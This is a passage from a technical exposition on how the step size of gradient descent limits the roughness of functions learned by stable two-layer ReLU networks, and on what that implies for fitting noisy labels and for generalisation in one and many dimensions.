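and $g^-(x)$ is the same expression with $X<x$ and $x-X$. A function can bend at $x$ using either kind of neuron, so the bound has to use the smaller value, $g(x)=\min\{g^-(x),g^+(x)\}$. Outside the range of the data, $g$ is zero. This gives

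$$\lambda_{\max}(H)\ge1+2\int|f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx .$$

If several neurons share a knot, their slope changes may partly cancel, which only makes the integral smaller. A stable minimum has sharpness of at most $2/\eta$, so every stable interpolating solution satisfies

$$\int|f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx\;\le\;\frac1\eta-\frac12 .$$

The left side is the weighted roughness of the function. Its upper limit falls as the step size grows, and applies to networks of any width and any starting point. At $\eta=2$ the limit is zero, so a stable exact fit must be a straight line across the data. Above $\eta=2$ no exact fit is stable, because the output bias alone gives a curvature of at least 1.

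The result also holds for SGD with any batch size, if stability means the expected distance from the minimum stays bounded. In the linearised update, the average of many SGD runs follows GD exactly, so if GD moves away from a minimum, the expected distance under SGD grows too.

### Where bending is cheap

For inputs spread evenly over $[-1,1]$, the formula for $g$ can be worked out by hand. To the right of a point $x\ge0$ lies a share $(1-x)/2$ of the inputs, at a mean distance of $(1-x)/2$ from $x$ and with a mean of $(1+x)/2$. By symmetry,

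$$g(x)=\Big(\frac{1-|x|}{2}\Big)^3\sqrt{1+\Big(\frac{1+|x|}{2}\Big)^2}.$$

The next table gives the weight at several points and the largest slope change the bound allows for a function with only one knot.

| Position of the knot | Weight g | Largest slope change, η = 0.5 | Largest slope change, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.140 | 11 | 68 |
| ±0.25 | 0.062 | 24 | 153 |
| ±0.5 | 0.020 | 77 | 486 |
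| ±0.75 | 0.0026 | 578 | 3,660 |
| ±0.9 | 0.00017 | 8,700 | 55,100 |
| ±1 | 0 | no limit | no limit |

The weight is largest in the middle and falls to zero at the ends. A neuron that is active only to the right of a knot near the right end affects few predictions. The formula multiplies the square of the share of active inputs by their distance from the knot, which accounts for the cube. A function can therefore bend a lot near or beyond the edge of the data with little effect on the sharpness of the minimum. Mulayoff and colleagues found the same shape for Gaussian and Laplace data.

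The bound is only a necessary condition. A function with low weighted roughness may still have no stable implementation, and even if it has one, GD may not reach it.

### What gradient descent learned in the experiments

In their first experiment, Mulayoff and colleagues trained a network of 80 neurons on 10 random points with $\eta=0.0001$. They then repeated the run from the same initialization but tripled the step size once the loss had fallen below 0.1. The loss jumped, and GD then reached a different exact fit that bent less, especially where $g$ was large.

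They also trained a network on another 10 points with 200 step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.5, always from the same starting point. To avoid divergence, they raised the step size gradually over the first 500,000 steps. Two runs converged during this warm-up and 15 did not reach an exact fit, which left 183 to compare. The functions became smoother as $\eta$ grew, especially in the middle of the data. With a large step size, the function was flat in the middle, and much of its bending was outside the range of the data, where $g$ is zero. The final sharpness was at $2/\eta$ across these runs, and the lower bound was close to the sharpness of the flattest implementation of each function.

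The scale of the initial weights determined the step size at which this effect began. With large initial weights, any increase in step size gave a flatter, smoother fit. With moderate ones, GD reached the same minimum at every step size up to a threshold, because that minimum was already flat enough for all of them. The bound still holds below the threshold, but it doesn't determine which function GD learns.

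The theorem also has a gap at large step sizes. Like the stability condition itself, it does not cover minima with a knot exactly on a training input, which is where the smoothest exact fits tend to have their knots. Mulayoff and colleagues proved a second theorem for such fits, using a stricter definition of stability and adding an error term that depends on the size of the weights and the number of surplus neurons per training example. This term is small when there are few surplus neurons, but for a network of 80 neurons that fits 10 points with a function of ten knots, it exceeds 20, while $1/\eta-\tfrac12$ is only 9.5 at $\eta=0.1$. For heavily overparameterised networks, the evidence that the original bound holds at these minima is therefore mainly experimental.

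### Solutions that do not interpolate

The derivation up to this point uses the assumption of an exact fit only once, in the formula for the Hessian. If some error remains, the Hessian has a second part:

$$H=\frac1n\sum_j\nabla_\theta f(x_j)\nabla_\theta f(x_j)^\top+\frac1n\sum_j\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big)\nabla^2_\theta f(x_j).$$

Qiao and colleagues bound the two parts separately. The lower bound on the top eigenvalue of the first part doesn't involve the labels, so it still holds. The sharpness is at least the curvature along the corresponding eigenvector $q$, so they only need to show that the second part cannot lower this curvature by much.

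By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second part changes the curvature along $q$ by at most the root-mean-square prediction error, $\sqrt{2L}$, times the largest value of $|q^\top\nabla^2_\theta f(x_j)\,q|$. The latter factor measures how far the prediction is from being linear in the parameters, and it doesn't grow with the number of neurons.

When neuron $i$ is active, its output is $v_i(w_ix+b_i)$. The only second derivatives that aren't zero are the mixed ones, $x$ for the pair $v_i,w_i$ and 1 for the pair $v_i,b_i$. Derivatives that mix two different neurons are all zero. The matrix $\nabla^2_\theta f(x)$ therefore consists of separate blocks, one for each neuron:

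$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&x\\0&0&1\\x&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of this block are 0 and $\pm\sqrt{1+x^2}$. Extra neurons add more blocks, but the largest eigenvalue of a matrix made of separate blocks is the largest among the blocks, not their sum. It doesn't depend on the size of the weights either. If all inputs lie in $[-x_{\max},x_{\max}]$ with $x_{\max}\ge1$, the factor is at most $2x_{\max}$, whatever the width. (For a smaller range, 1 takes the place of $x_{\max}$.)

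Halving everything, as before, gives the general bound for stable solutions:

$$\int|f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx\;\le\;\frac1\eta-\frac12+x_{\max}\sqrt{2L(\theta)} .$$

Leaving some error raises the limit modestly. If $x_{\max}=1$ and the root-mean-square error is 0.5, the limit at $\eta=0.4$ rises from 2 to 2.5. An exact fit to noisy labels does not raise the limit, and it has to bend at a large share of the training points, which becomes a problem as the sample grows.

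Qiao and colleagues prove the inequality for any parameter setting at which the loss has second derivatives, with half the sharpness in place of $1/\eta$. The inequality therefore also limits the function while GD oscillates at the edge of stability, even if the run never converges.

Qiao and colleagues trained a network of 100 neurons on 30 evenly spaced inputs, with noisy labels from a tent-shaped function. At large step sizes, most knots ended up outside the range of the data, one beyond $x=-800$. A neuron whose knot lies outside that range is either off or linear on all the training inputs, so it adds no bend between them. Many of the remaining neurons became copies of one another on the data, which left a function with few knots. Even at $\eta=0.01$, no knot lay exactly on a training input, so the solutions met the theorem's smoothness condition.

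### Networks with many inputs

With more than one input, a neuron bends the function along a whole hyperplane. In two dimensions, this is a crease along a straight line. Any neuron that depends on the input can be written as $a_i\max(u_i\cdot x-t_i,0)$, where $u_i$ is a unit vector at right angles to the crease, $t_i$ is the position of the crease along $u_i$, and $|a_i|$ is the size of the output weight times the length of the input-weight vector. Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved that a stable interpolating solution satisfies

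$$\sum_i|a_i|\,g(u_i,t_i)\;\le\;\frac1\eta-\frac12 .$$

The sum over neurons replaces the integral over $x$. Each term is again a slope change times a weight. To calculate the weight, one projects the training inputs onto $u_i$ and takes the smaller of the values for the two sides of the crease. On the side $u\cdot X>t$, the value is

$$P(u\cdot X>t)^2\;\mathbb E[u\cdot X-t\mid u\cdot X>t]\;\sqrt{1+\big\|\mathbb E[X\mid u\cdot X>t]\big\|^2}.$$

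The proof follows the same steps as in one dimension. Nacson and colleagues also express the sum as an integral of $|\Delta f|$ times a weight, where the Laplacian $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $f$ in each input direction. The weight can be negative at some points, but its integral over any hyperplane is nonnegative.

*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) also removes the assumption of an exact fit. If all inputs lie within a distance $R$ of the origin, a training loss of $L$ adds at most $(R+1)\sqrt{2L}$ to the limit, which again doesn't depend on the network's width. In high dimensions, however, the weight function shrinks much faster near the edge of the data, so the bound is far less restrictive there.

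Nacson and colleagues tested the bound on 100 random points in 20 dimensions with random labels, using 40 neurons. GD fit the labels almost exactly, with a loss below $10^{-8}$, at every reported step size. Larger steps led to smoother functions and larger biases, as expected if creases move away from the centre of the data. The final sharpness was at $2/\eta$, but each function also had a considerably flatter implementation, so GD had learned smoother functions than stability requires. In a second test, they trained 200 neurons by SGD to distinguish the digits 0 and 1, using 512 images. Larger steps again led to smoother functions.

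A function can look simple and still have high weighted roughness. One example is the pyramid $\max(1-|x_1|-\dots-|x_d|,0)$ in two or more dimensions, with training points all around it. Nacson and colleagues prove that its weighted roughness is infinite, so stable two-layer networks cannot approximate it arbitrarily well at any fixed step size. The pyramid's creases end, but a neuron's crease runs across the whole input space, and a two-layer network would need ever larger weights to cancel the extra length. A network with one more hidden layer represents the pyramid exactly, and GD with a suitable step size converged to that representation. The roughness limit for two-layer networks therefore does not carry over unchanged to deeper ones.

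Nacson and colleagues also have a result in the opposite direction. For an odd number of inputs $d$, if a function fits the data and has $d+1$ sufficiently well-behaved derivatives, then some fixed step size allows stable two-layer networks to approximate it as closely as desired.

### Comparison with weight decay and lazy training

Weight decay adds a penalty on the squares of the weights to the training loss. With one input, the penalty for a neuron is proportional to $v_i^2+w_i^2$, which is at least $2|v_iw_i|$, with equality when the two weights have the same size. The same inequality is used for sharpness, but with factors that depend on the data. The least penalty for a given function is therefore proportional to the sum of the sizes of its slope changes, with $g=1$. Savarese and colleagues made this precise in 2019 for infinitely wide networks. As Mulayoff and colleagues report, a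 network with the smallest possible weights minimises the larger of $\int|f''|\,dx$ and $|f'(\infty)+f'(-\infty)|$, where $f'(\infty)$ and $f'(-\infty)$ are the slopes far to the right and left.

Weight decay and a large step size thus both restrict the absolute size of slope changes. Weight decay penalises a corner equally wherever it is, whereas the stability condition gives almost no weight to corners near the edge of the data. Weight decay also favours the smoother of any two functions that fit equally well. Stability only excludes functions above its limit, and the starting point and path of training determine which of the remaining functions GD reaches.

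Gradient flow has a different bias in the lazy regime, where the weights barely move. Qiao and colleagues cite a result by Jin and Montúfar that a wide ReLU network in this regime fits the data with a smooth cubic spline, a curve made of cubic pieces. This curve minimises the integral of $(f'')^2$ instead of $|f''|$.

Squaring $f''$ before integrating penalizes sharp bends more than gradual ones. Suppose the slope changes by $s$, evenly over a stretch of width $h$. The integral of $|f''|$ is $s$ for any $h$, so it is the same for a sharp corner and a gentle curve. The integral of $(f'')^2$ is $s^2/h$, which doubles whenever $h$ is halved and is infinite for a corner. Lazy training therefore spreads the bending over many neurons and rounds off the top of a tent-shaped function. A stable minimum can represent the same function with a single knot at the top, as long as the slope change is small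 enough for the step size.

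## With one-dimensional inputs, why do more noisy samples rule out interpolation?

With one-dimensional inputs, a curve that passes through many noisy labels has to bend much more than a function at a stable minimum can. The previous section showed that the weighted roughness of a stable interpolating solution is at most $1/\eta-\tfrac12$. This limit does not depend on the number of samples, but the bending required to follow the noise grows with the square of that number.

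Qiao and colleagues proved this for two-layer ReLU networks in a simple case. The $n$ inputs are equally spaced on an interval, the true function is zero everywhere, and the labels are independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. By their Theorem 3.1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function that interpolates these labels satisfies

$$\int|f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx\;\ge\;c\,\sigma n\Big(n-24\log\frac1\delta\Big),$$

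where $c$ is a positive constant. For large $n$, the right side is of order $\sigma n^2$. A stable solution can therefore interpolate only if $\eta$ is at most of order $1/(\sigma n^2)$. The number of neurons does not appear in either bound.

### How noise forces a curve to bend

Let the inputs run from $-1$ to 1, so that neighbours are $h=2/(n-1)$ apart, and join neighbouring points with straight lines. At an interior point, the slope of this connect-the-dots curve changes by

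$$\frac{y_{j+1}-2y_j+y_{j-1}}{h}.$$

The numerator is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2+4\sigma^2+\sigma^2=6\sigma^2$, so its average absolute value is about $1.95\sigma$. Dividing by $h$ gives an average slope change of about $0.98\,\sigma(n-1)$. The bends become sharper as $n$ grows because the points move closer together while the noise stays the same size. The number of bends also grows with $n$, so the total slope change grows like $n^2$.

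Rounding off the corners does not reduce this total. By the mean value theorem, a smooth curve through two neighbouring points must somewhere between them have the same slope as the line that joins them. The same is true for the next pair of points, so the curve's slope must change by at least as much as the slope changes from one line to the next, even if it changes more gradually.

An interpolating curve also has to bend near almost every label, including those in the middle of the data, so it can't bend only at the edges, where the weight $g$ is close to zero. For $x$ in the middle half of the interval, $g(x)$ is at least $1/64$ for any $n$, and Qiao and colleagues need only this half for their argument. They divide the points in it into about $n/6$ groups of three neighbours. No two groups share a label, so their slope changes are independent, and it is very unlikely that most of them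 are small.

Moving all the inputs closer together or further apart makes little difference. Halving the length of the interval doubles the slopes but also halves the distances that enter $g$. Random spacing makes interpolation harder because some neighbouring inputs are very close together, so the curve between them has to be very steep.

This result requires noisy labels. If the labels come from a smooth function without noise, neighbouring slopes become more alike as the points get closer. The weighted roughness of the connect-the-dots curve then approaches that of the function itself as the number of samples grows. For $f_0(x)=x^2$ on $[-1,1]$, it approaches about 0.15, so the roughness bound excludes interpolation only at step sizes above about 1.5.

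### How small does the step size have to be?

The theorem's constants are too loose to give realistic step sizes, but one can estimate the weighted roughness directly. On $[-1,1]$, with evenly spread inputs, the integral of $g$ is about 0.073. There are about $n/2$ points per unit of length, each with an average slope change of about $0.98\sigma n$, so

$$\int|f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx\;\approx\;0.98\,\sigma n\cdot\frac n2\cdot0.073\;\approx\;0.036\,\sigma n^2 .$$

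This is an average over the noise for the connect-the-dots curve. No other interpolating curve can do much better when $n$ is large, because $g$ hardly changes between neighbouring points. With $\sigma=1$, the estimate gives:

| Samples n | Average slope change at a point | Weighted roughness | Largest step size that allows interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28 | 32 | about 0.03 |
| 100 | 97 | 360 | about 0.003 |
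| 300 | 290 | 3,200 | about 0.0003 |
| 1,000 | 980 | 36,000 | about 0.00003 |

With 30 samples, the roughness for a particular draw of the noise typically differs from the average by about a quarter. This variation shrinks as $n$ grows.

The constants in the proof of Theorem 3.1 give a much weaker guarantee. For 95% confidence, the bound gives no information unless $n$ is above 72. At $n=1{,}000$, it excludes interpolation for step sizes above 0.002, a threshold about 70 times the estimated limit. Both versions depend on $n$ in the same way, which is the main point of the theorem.

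By this estimate, a stable solution at a fixed step size can interpolate at most about $5.3/\sqrt{\sigma\eta}$ samples. With $\eta=0.1$, the limit is about 17 samples when $\sigma=1$ and 170 when $\sigma=0.01$, so weaker noise raises the limit but does not remove it.

The result also describes the loss itself, whatever algorithm minimises it. The sharpness of an interpolating solution is at least one plus twice its weighted roughness, which is about 700 for $n=100$ and $\sigma=1$. Qiao and colleagues conclude that every interpolating solution at which the loss has second derivatives is a very sharp minimum. They suggest that this explains why, as Zhang and colleagues observed, networks take longer to fit noisy labels.

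### Coming close to interpolation

A stable solution can't avoid the theorem by missing every label by a tiny amount. Its curve can be much smoother than the labels only if its prediction errors $r_1,\dots,r_n$ cancel most of the jumps between neighbouring labels, and very small errors can't do that.

The triangle and Cauchy–Schwarz inequalities make this roughly quantitative. On $[-1,1]$, errors with root-mean-square size $r$ can remove at most about $0.11\,rn^2$ from the weighted roughness. The noise contributes $0.036\,\sigma n^2$, and the stability limit becomes negligible next to these terms as $n$ grows, so $r$ must be at least about $\sigma/3$. This is only a lower bound, and the generalisation results below suggest that the training error usually stays much closer to $\sigma$.

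The roughness bound also applies while GD oscillates at the edge of stability, so even a run that never converges cannot fit a large noisy sample almost exactly at any point in this phase.

### Why do very wide networks still interpolate?

Theorem 3.1 holds for any width, yet Du and colleagues proved that GD with a constant step size fits any labels if the network is wide enough. The two results are compatible because Du and colleagues divide the sum of the $k$ neurons' outputs by $\sqrt k$, whereas Qiao and colleagues use the sum itself.

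If one repeats the previous section's derivation with the sum divided by $\sqrt k$, a stable interpolating solution has to satisfy

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\int|f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx\;\le\;\frac1\eta-\frac12 .$$

Apart from the output bias, training this network with step size $\eta$ is the same as training the undivided one with step size $\eta/\sqrt k$. Extra width therefore acts like a smaller step. In the example with 100 samples and $\sigma=1$, a network of 10,000 neurons could interpolate at step sizes up to about 0.25 instead of 0.003. If $k$ grows as fast as $n^4$, the limit on $\eta$ no longer falls as $n$ increases. (Du and colleagues also keep the output weights fixed, so the derivation does not apply to their network without changes.)

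The result therefore holds at any width under the standard parameterization, but not at every width under the scaling that leads to lazy training.

### What stable solutions look like instead

As the previous section showed, leaving some training error raises the roughness limit by $x_{\max}$ times the root-mean-square error. Qiao and colleagues assume that GD fits the training data at least as well as the true function does. The true function misses each label by its noise, so its root-mean-square training error is about $\sigma$. Under this assumption, the limit is therefore about

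$$\frac1\eta-\frac12+\sigma x_{\max}.$$

Noise raises the limit on weighted roughness by a fixed amount, however many samples there are. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\sigma=x_{\max}=1$, the limit is about 10.5, but an exact fit to 100 samples needs about 360, so GD has to average over neighbouring labels instead of following each one.

A limit on bending also makes overfitting harder. Qiao and colleagues prove this for the generalisation gap, the difference between the mean squared error on the training data and on new data. If the labels and predictions are bounded, the gap for a stable solution is at most of order

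$$\Big(\frac{1/\eta+C}{n^2}\Big)^{1/5}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $C$ depends on the range of the inputs and labels. At a fixed step size, this shrinks like $n^{-2/5}$. The result covers every stable solution at which the loss has second derivatives, so it does not require GD to have reached a low training loss. It also allows any relation between inputs and labels.

The proof works only away from the edges of the data, on an interval where $g$ is at least some positive constant. There, the limit on weighted roughness becomes a limit on the total slope change. A finite list of functions can approximate every bounded function within this limit to accuracy $\epsilon$, and the logarithm of the list's length is of order $\epsilon^{-1/2}$. For this list, the largest gap between training error and expected error is of order $\epsilon^{-1/4}n^{-1/2}$. The approximation adds an error of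 order $\epsilon$, and choosing $\epsilon=n^{-2/5}$ balances the two terms.

For inputs drawn uniformly from $[-1,1]$, the interval can be $[-\tfrac23,\tfrac23]$, which contains about two thirds of the data. Qiao and colleagues also sampled 1,000 points each from uniform, normal, Laplace and mixed normal distributions, restricted to $[-1,1]$. In every case, they found that $g\ge0.002$ throughout an interval containing at least 65% of the points.

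### Error against the true function

A small generalisation gap isn't enough for accurate predictions, because a function can do equally badly on old and new data. Qiao and colleagues therefore also bound the mean squared error against the true function at the training inputs, again away from the edges:

$$\text{error}\;\lesssim\;\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big)^{4/5}\Big(\frac{x_{\max}}{\eta}+\sigma x_{\max}^2\Big)^{2/5}.$$

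This bound leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. It requires three further assumptions:

- The true function bends little enough to satisfy a similar roughness limit.
- The network's weights are bounded.
- The training error on the interval is at most that of the true function, or roughly the noise level.

At a fixed step size, the error bound shrinks like $n^{-4/5}$, so ten times as much data reduces it by a factor of about six. No method has a better worst-case rate for functions with a bounded total slope change. The error of an interpolating solution stays at about $\sigma^2$.

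Both bounds contain $1/\eta$, which connects them to Theorem 3.1. If the step size shrinks in proportion to $1/n^2$, so that stable solutions can keep interpolating as the sample grows, the powers of $n$ cancel in both bounds. Their guarantee against overfitting then stops improving with more data.

The rate of $n^{-4/5}$ is faster than any kernel method can guarantee, including a network in the lazy regime. For fixed inputs, these methods predict with weighted averages of the labels, and the weights do not depend on the labels, so the methods cannot smooth heavily where the true function is straight and still keep a sharp corner elsewhere. *Divided Differences, Falling Factorials, and Discrete Splines* (2020) describes such linear smoothers as quite suboptimal for this kind of function.

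The literature is less clear on how much slower kernel methods are. Qiao and colleagues give $n^{-2/3}$ as the best possible rate for kernel methods. *Additive Models with Trend Filtering* (2017), which relies on results by Donoho and Johnstone from 1998, has a general formula that gives $n^{-3/4}$ for functions with a bounded total slope change. In that formula, $n^{-2/3}$ is the optimal rate for a rougher class of functions, which may have jumps, so $n^{-3/4}$ looks like the right rate here. The advantage over kernels is then a factor of only $n^{1/20}$, about 2 for a million samples, and the logarithmic factors could hide it in practice.

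### The edges of the data

Near the edges, stability allows the learned function to bend much more, and the error guarantees get worse. Liang and colleagues extended the analysis to the whole interval. For one-dimensional inputs, they prove an upper bound on the error of order $n^{-4/11}$ and show that no method can guarantee a rate better than $n^{-1/2}$ for functions that satisfy the weighted roughness limit. With 1,000 samples and constants ignored, these rates give 0.08 and 0.03, compared with 0.004 for the interior rate.

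Their upper bound also relies on a stricter assumption about training, that the network fits each label at least as closely as the true function does. Qiao and colleagues assume this only for the total over all labels. So stable solutions may be close to optimal in the middle of the data and still make sizeable errors at the ends.

### Experiments

Qiao and colleagues tested the theory in the tent-function experiment from the previous section, with 30 samples and 100 neurons. The inputs lay between $-0.5$ and 0.5, the tent had a height of 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5.

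As the step size decreased from 0.4 to 0.01, the number of distinct active neurons increased, and so did the number of knots. At the smallest step sizes, the function began to follow the noise. This fits the roughness estimate, which rules out interpolation only for step sizes above about $\eta=0.07$ with these inputs and this noise level.

The error against the true function followed a U-shaped curve, high at large step sizes, where the learned function was too simple, and at small ones, where it fit the noise. Statisticians would expect such a curve from varying the strength of a smoothness penalty, but here only the step size varied, with no penalty or early stopping.

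The training error fell below the noise level after a few iterations across a wide range of step sizes, so the assumption behind the $n^{-4/5}$ bound held in these runs. The neurons also changed greatly from their initial state, so training was not lazy. The runs support the predicted effect of the step size, but they all used 30 samples, so they don't test how the limit changes with $n$.

For comparison, Qiao and colleagues fit the same kind of data exactly by adjusting only the output weights of a random network and choosing the smallest weights that worked. With 30 neurons, barely enough to interpolate, the function swung enormously. With more neurons it became smoother, but it still followed the noise.

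The problem remains even if one trains all the weights and chooses the smallest ones that interpolate. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, 2024) shows that overfitting for these solutions is tempered in absolute error but catastrophic in squared error. So in one dimension, most of the exact fits that a large step size excludes are ones a user would not want.

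### Does gradient descent converge to a good solution?

Theorem 3.1 rules out stable interpolating solutions but does not prove that GD converges to anything. A run may diverge, keep oscillating, or settle at a minimum with a high training loss. Qiao and colleagues say they cannot guarantee a training loss below the noise level and rely on experiments for this. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, use the same approach for classification and call its connection to GD "somewhat loose".

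The argument also has a technical gap. The roughness bound does not cover minima with a knot exactly on a training input, and the connect-the-dots curve has all its knots there. Liang and colleagues argue that a randomly started run has probability zero of visiting such a point, but this does not rule out a run that gets ever closer to one without reaching it. The bound does apply to the ordinary points nearby, where the predictions are almost the same, so the sharpness there is also of order $\sigma n^2$. GD would have to converge through a region that is too sharp for its step size, which seems unlikely but is not impossible.

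The step size also has to stay constant. If a schedule reduces it, the limit $2/\eta$ rises, and interpolating solutions can become stable again. With the 5% cuts that Zhang and colleagues used, the step size would fall from 0.1 to 0.003 in about 70 passes through the data, which is small enough to allow interpolation in the example with 100 samples.

A very large step size can also prevent GD from learning the true function, because the limit on roughness applies to that function too. For example, $f_0(x)=\sin(10x)$ on $[-1,1]$ has a weighted roughness of about 4.6. With $\sigma=0.5$, no stable network can match it closely if $\eta$ is above about 0.22. GD then flattens some of the waves, and adding more data at that step size does not restore them.

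With 100 samples, the estimate rules out interpolation of these labels at step sizes above about 0.006. Between 0.006 and 0.22, the roughness limit allows the true function but not an exact fit to the noise. With 1,000 samples, this range starts at about 0.00006 and still ends at 0.22. Adding samples thus widens this range, although a stable solution can still follow some of the noise near the lower end.

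According to *Flatness and Generalization* (2026), stability has so far led to generalisation bounds in only a few settings, namely two-layer ReLU networks and diagonal networks (simple linear models whose coefficients are products of weights).

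## Does interpolation also fail when inputs have many dimensions?

It depends on where the inputs lie. If they all lie on a sphere, a very flat network can fit any labels exactly, noise included. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, proved this for two-layer ReLU networks and $n$ distinct inputs at distance 1 from the origin, in two or more dimensions. If no label is larger than $D$ in absolute value, some network with at most $n$ neurons interpolates the data and has sharpness

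$$\lambda_{\max}(H)\;\le\;1+\frac{D^2+2}{n}.$$

With $D=1$ and $n=100$ the bound is 1.03, so this exact fit is a stable minimum at step sizes up to about 1.94. More samples bring the bound closer to 1. When the inputs lie on a line, the sharpness of an exact fit to noise grows like $n^2$. For 1,000 labels of pure Gaussian noise with $\sigma=1$, it is about 72,000 or more by the previous section's estimate. When the inputs lie on a sphere, an exact fit to 1,000 such labels can have sharpness below 1.02, provided that all the labels are between $-4$ and $4$, as they usually are.

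### One neuron for each point

The construction works because a hyperplane can separate any training input on a sphere from all the others. For inputs of length 1, the product $x_i\cdot x_k$ equals 1 if $i=k$ and is smaller otherwise. Neuron $k$ uses $x_k$ as its input weights and a threshold $b_k$ between 1 and the largest of the other products, so it is active only on the training input $x_k$. An output weight of $y_k/(1-b_k)$ then makes the prediction at $x_k$ equal to $y_k$.

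We can find the sharpness by rescaling each neuron so that its output weight is 1 or −1, which leaves the function unchanged. The squared derivatives of the prediction at $x_k$ are then 1 for the input weights together, 1 for the threshold and $y_k^2$ for the output weight. No other training prediction depends on these parameters, and the loss averages over $n$ examples, so the neuron contributes a curvature of only $(2+y_k^2)/n$. The curvatures of different neurons do not add up, because they belong to separate directions in parameter space. The 1 in the bound comes from the output bias, which shifts all predictions together. Without this bias, the sharpness in the example would be at most 0.03.

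The weights can be very large. For 100 evenly spaced points on a circle, with each threshold halfway between its two limits, a neuron needs input weights with a norm of about 1,000 to fit a label of 1. The sharpness still stays low because it depends only on how the training predictions respond to small changes in the parameters.

When inputs lie on a line, a single neuron can isolate a data point only if that point is at one of the two ends. Each neuron is active on all the data to one side of its knot, so a spike at an interior point takes three neurons whose slopes cancel everywhere else. A small change to one of these neurons changes many predictions.

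The thresholds are essential too. If the hidden neurons have none, every crease passes through the centre of the sphere, and each neuron is active on about half of any evenly spread sample. For this case, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues give a generalisation gap that shrinks about as fast as $n^{-1/4}$.

The theorem proves that a flat exact fit exists, but not that GD finds one. GD did find one in an experiment by Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, who trained a network of 1,024 neurons on 2,000 points from a sphere in 50 dimensions. The labels came from a quadratic function plus noise of variance 1. With $\eta=0.4$, GD fit the noisy labels in fewer than 2,000 steps. The final mean squared error against the true function was 1.02, about what an exact fit to the noise would give. Most neurons were active on less than 10% of the points, and many of these had large weights.

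The sharpness in this run hovered around $2/\eta=5$, so GD did not need an especially flat exact fit, only a stable one. (The experiment also limited the length of the gradient to 50, so some early steps may have been shorter than those of plain GD.)

### Can a network that memorises be flatter than one that generalises?

*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) compares two networks that fit the training data exactly. The inputs are corners of a hypercube, where every coordinate is 1 or −1, so they all lie on a sphere. The label depends on only $C$ of the $d$ coordinates. One network memorises the training data, with one neuron for each point. The other has one neuron for each of the $2^C$ patterns that the relevant coordinates can form, and it labels every corner correctly.

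The memorising network and the one that generalises are equally flat when flatness is measured by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues. This is because every training input activates exactly one neuron in either network, with the same effect on the trace. The networks do differ in the size of their weights. With 1,000 training points, $d=40$, $C=3$ and the simplest scaling of the weights, the squared norm of the parameters is about 1.6 million for the memorising network and 64 for the one that generalises.

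In this example, the memorising network is even less sharp than the better one. Direct calculation gives a sharpness of 0.042 for the memorising network and at least 0.6 for the better one, assuming the points divide evenly among the eight patterns. Each neuron in the better network handles 125 points, so changing its weights affects the loss far more.

Flatness can still be useful despite examples like this one. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found that whether flatness guarantees generalisation in two-layer ReLU networks depends on the data and the architecture. In some cases it does, while in others some of the flattest models generalise badly. *Flatness and Generalization* proves that, for Gaussian inputs, little label noise and networks without thresholds, an exact fit generalises if its trace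 is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. GD with a fixed step size isn't guaranteed to find a fit with a trace that small.

### Half-space depth

Stability depends on how easily a hyperplane can separate a few points from the rest of the data, which Liang, Cloninger and colleagues measure by half-space depth. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data, counting the point itself, that a hyperplane through it can leave on one side. Depth is about ½ in the middle of a line and $1/n$ for every one of $n$ points on a sphere, and most datasets lie somewhere between these two cases.

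If a neuron's crease passes through a point of depth $T$, at least a share $T$ of the data lies on each side of it, so the neuron affects many predictions whichever side it is active on. The weight $g$ from the roughness bound therefore cannot be very small there, so stability limits how sharply the network can bend. If the crease passes only through shallow points, stability allows the neuron's weights to be much larger.

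### Why the protection collapses near the surface of a ball

For inputs spread evenly over a ball of radius 1, Liang and colleagues calculated how $g$ depends on the distance $t$ between the crease and the centre. Near the surface, it falls like

$$g\;\propto\;(1-|t|)^{d+2}.$$

The exponent comes from the shape of the cap that the crease cuts off. A cap of height $h=1-|t|$ has a width of order $\sqrt h$ in each of the other $d-1$ directions, so its volume is proportional to $h\cdot h^{(d-1)/2}=h^{(d+1)/2}$. In $g$, squaring the share of active inputs gives $h^{d+1}$, and their mean distance from the crease gives another factor of $h$.

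Working out the full formula for a very large sample gives these weights:

| Distance of the crease from the centre | Weight g, d = 1 | Weight g, d = 5 | Weight g, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.082 | 0.044 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.0017 | 0.0000036 |
| 0.9 | 0.00017 | 0.00000005 | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ |

In high dimensions, most of the data also lies near the surface. The outer tenth of the radius holds 10% of the volume in one dimension, 41% in five and 88% in 20. The number of separate caps that fit around the surface grows exponentially with the dimension.

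A network can therefore fit noise and stay below the stability limit if each neuron has large weights but is active on only a few points near the surface. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering, because the creases break the dataset into small pieces. Because each neuron is rarely active, the stability condition doesn't limit the weights as expected.

Liang, Cloninger and colleagues suggest informally why GD might end up there. A neuron's gradient comes only from the examples that activate it. If its crease moves outwards until only a few examples still activate the neuron, and the network fits those few well, almost no gradient is left to move the crease back towards the middle of the data.

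### How much data does it take in a ball?

Stable solutions still generalise when the inputs come from a ball, if there is enough data. Liang and colleagues prove that, for bounded labels and predictions, the generalisation gap of every stable solution is at most of order $n^{-1/(2d+2)}$, up to logarithmic factors.

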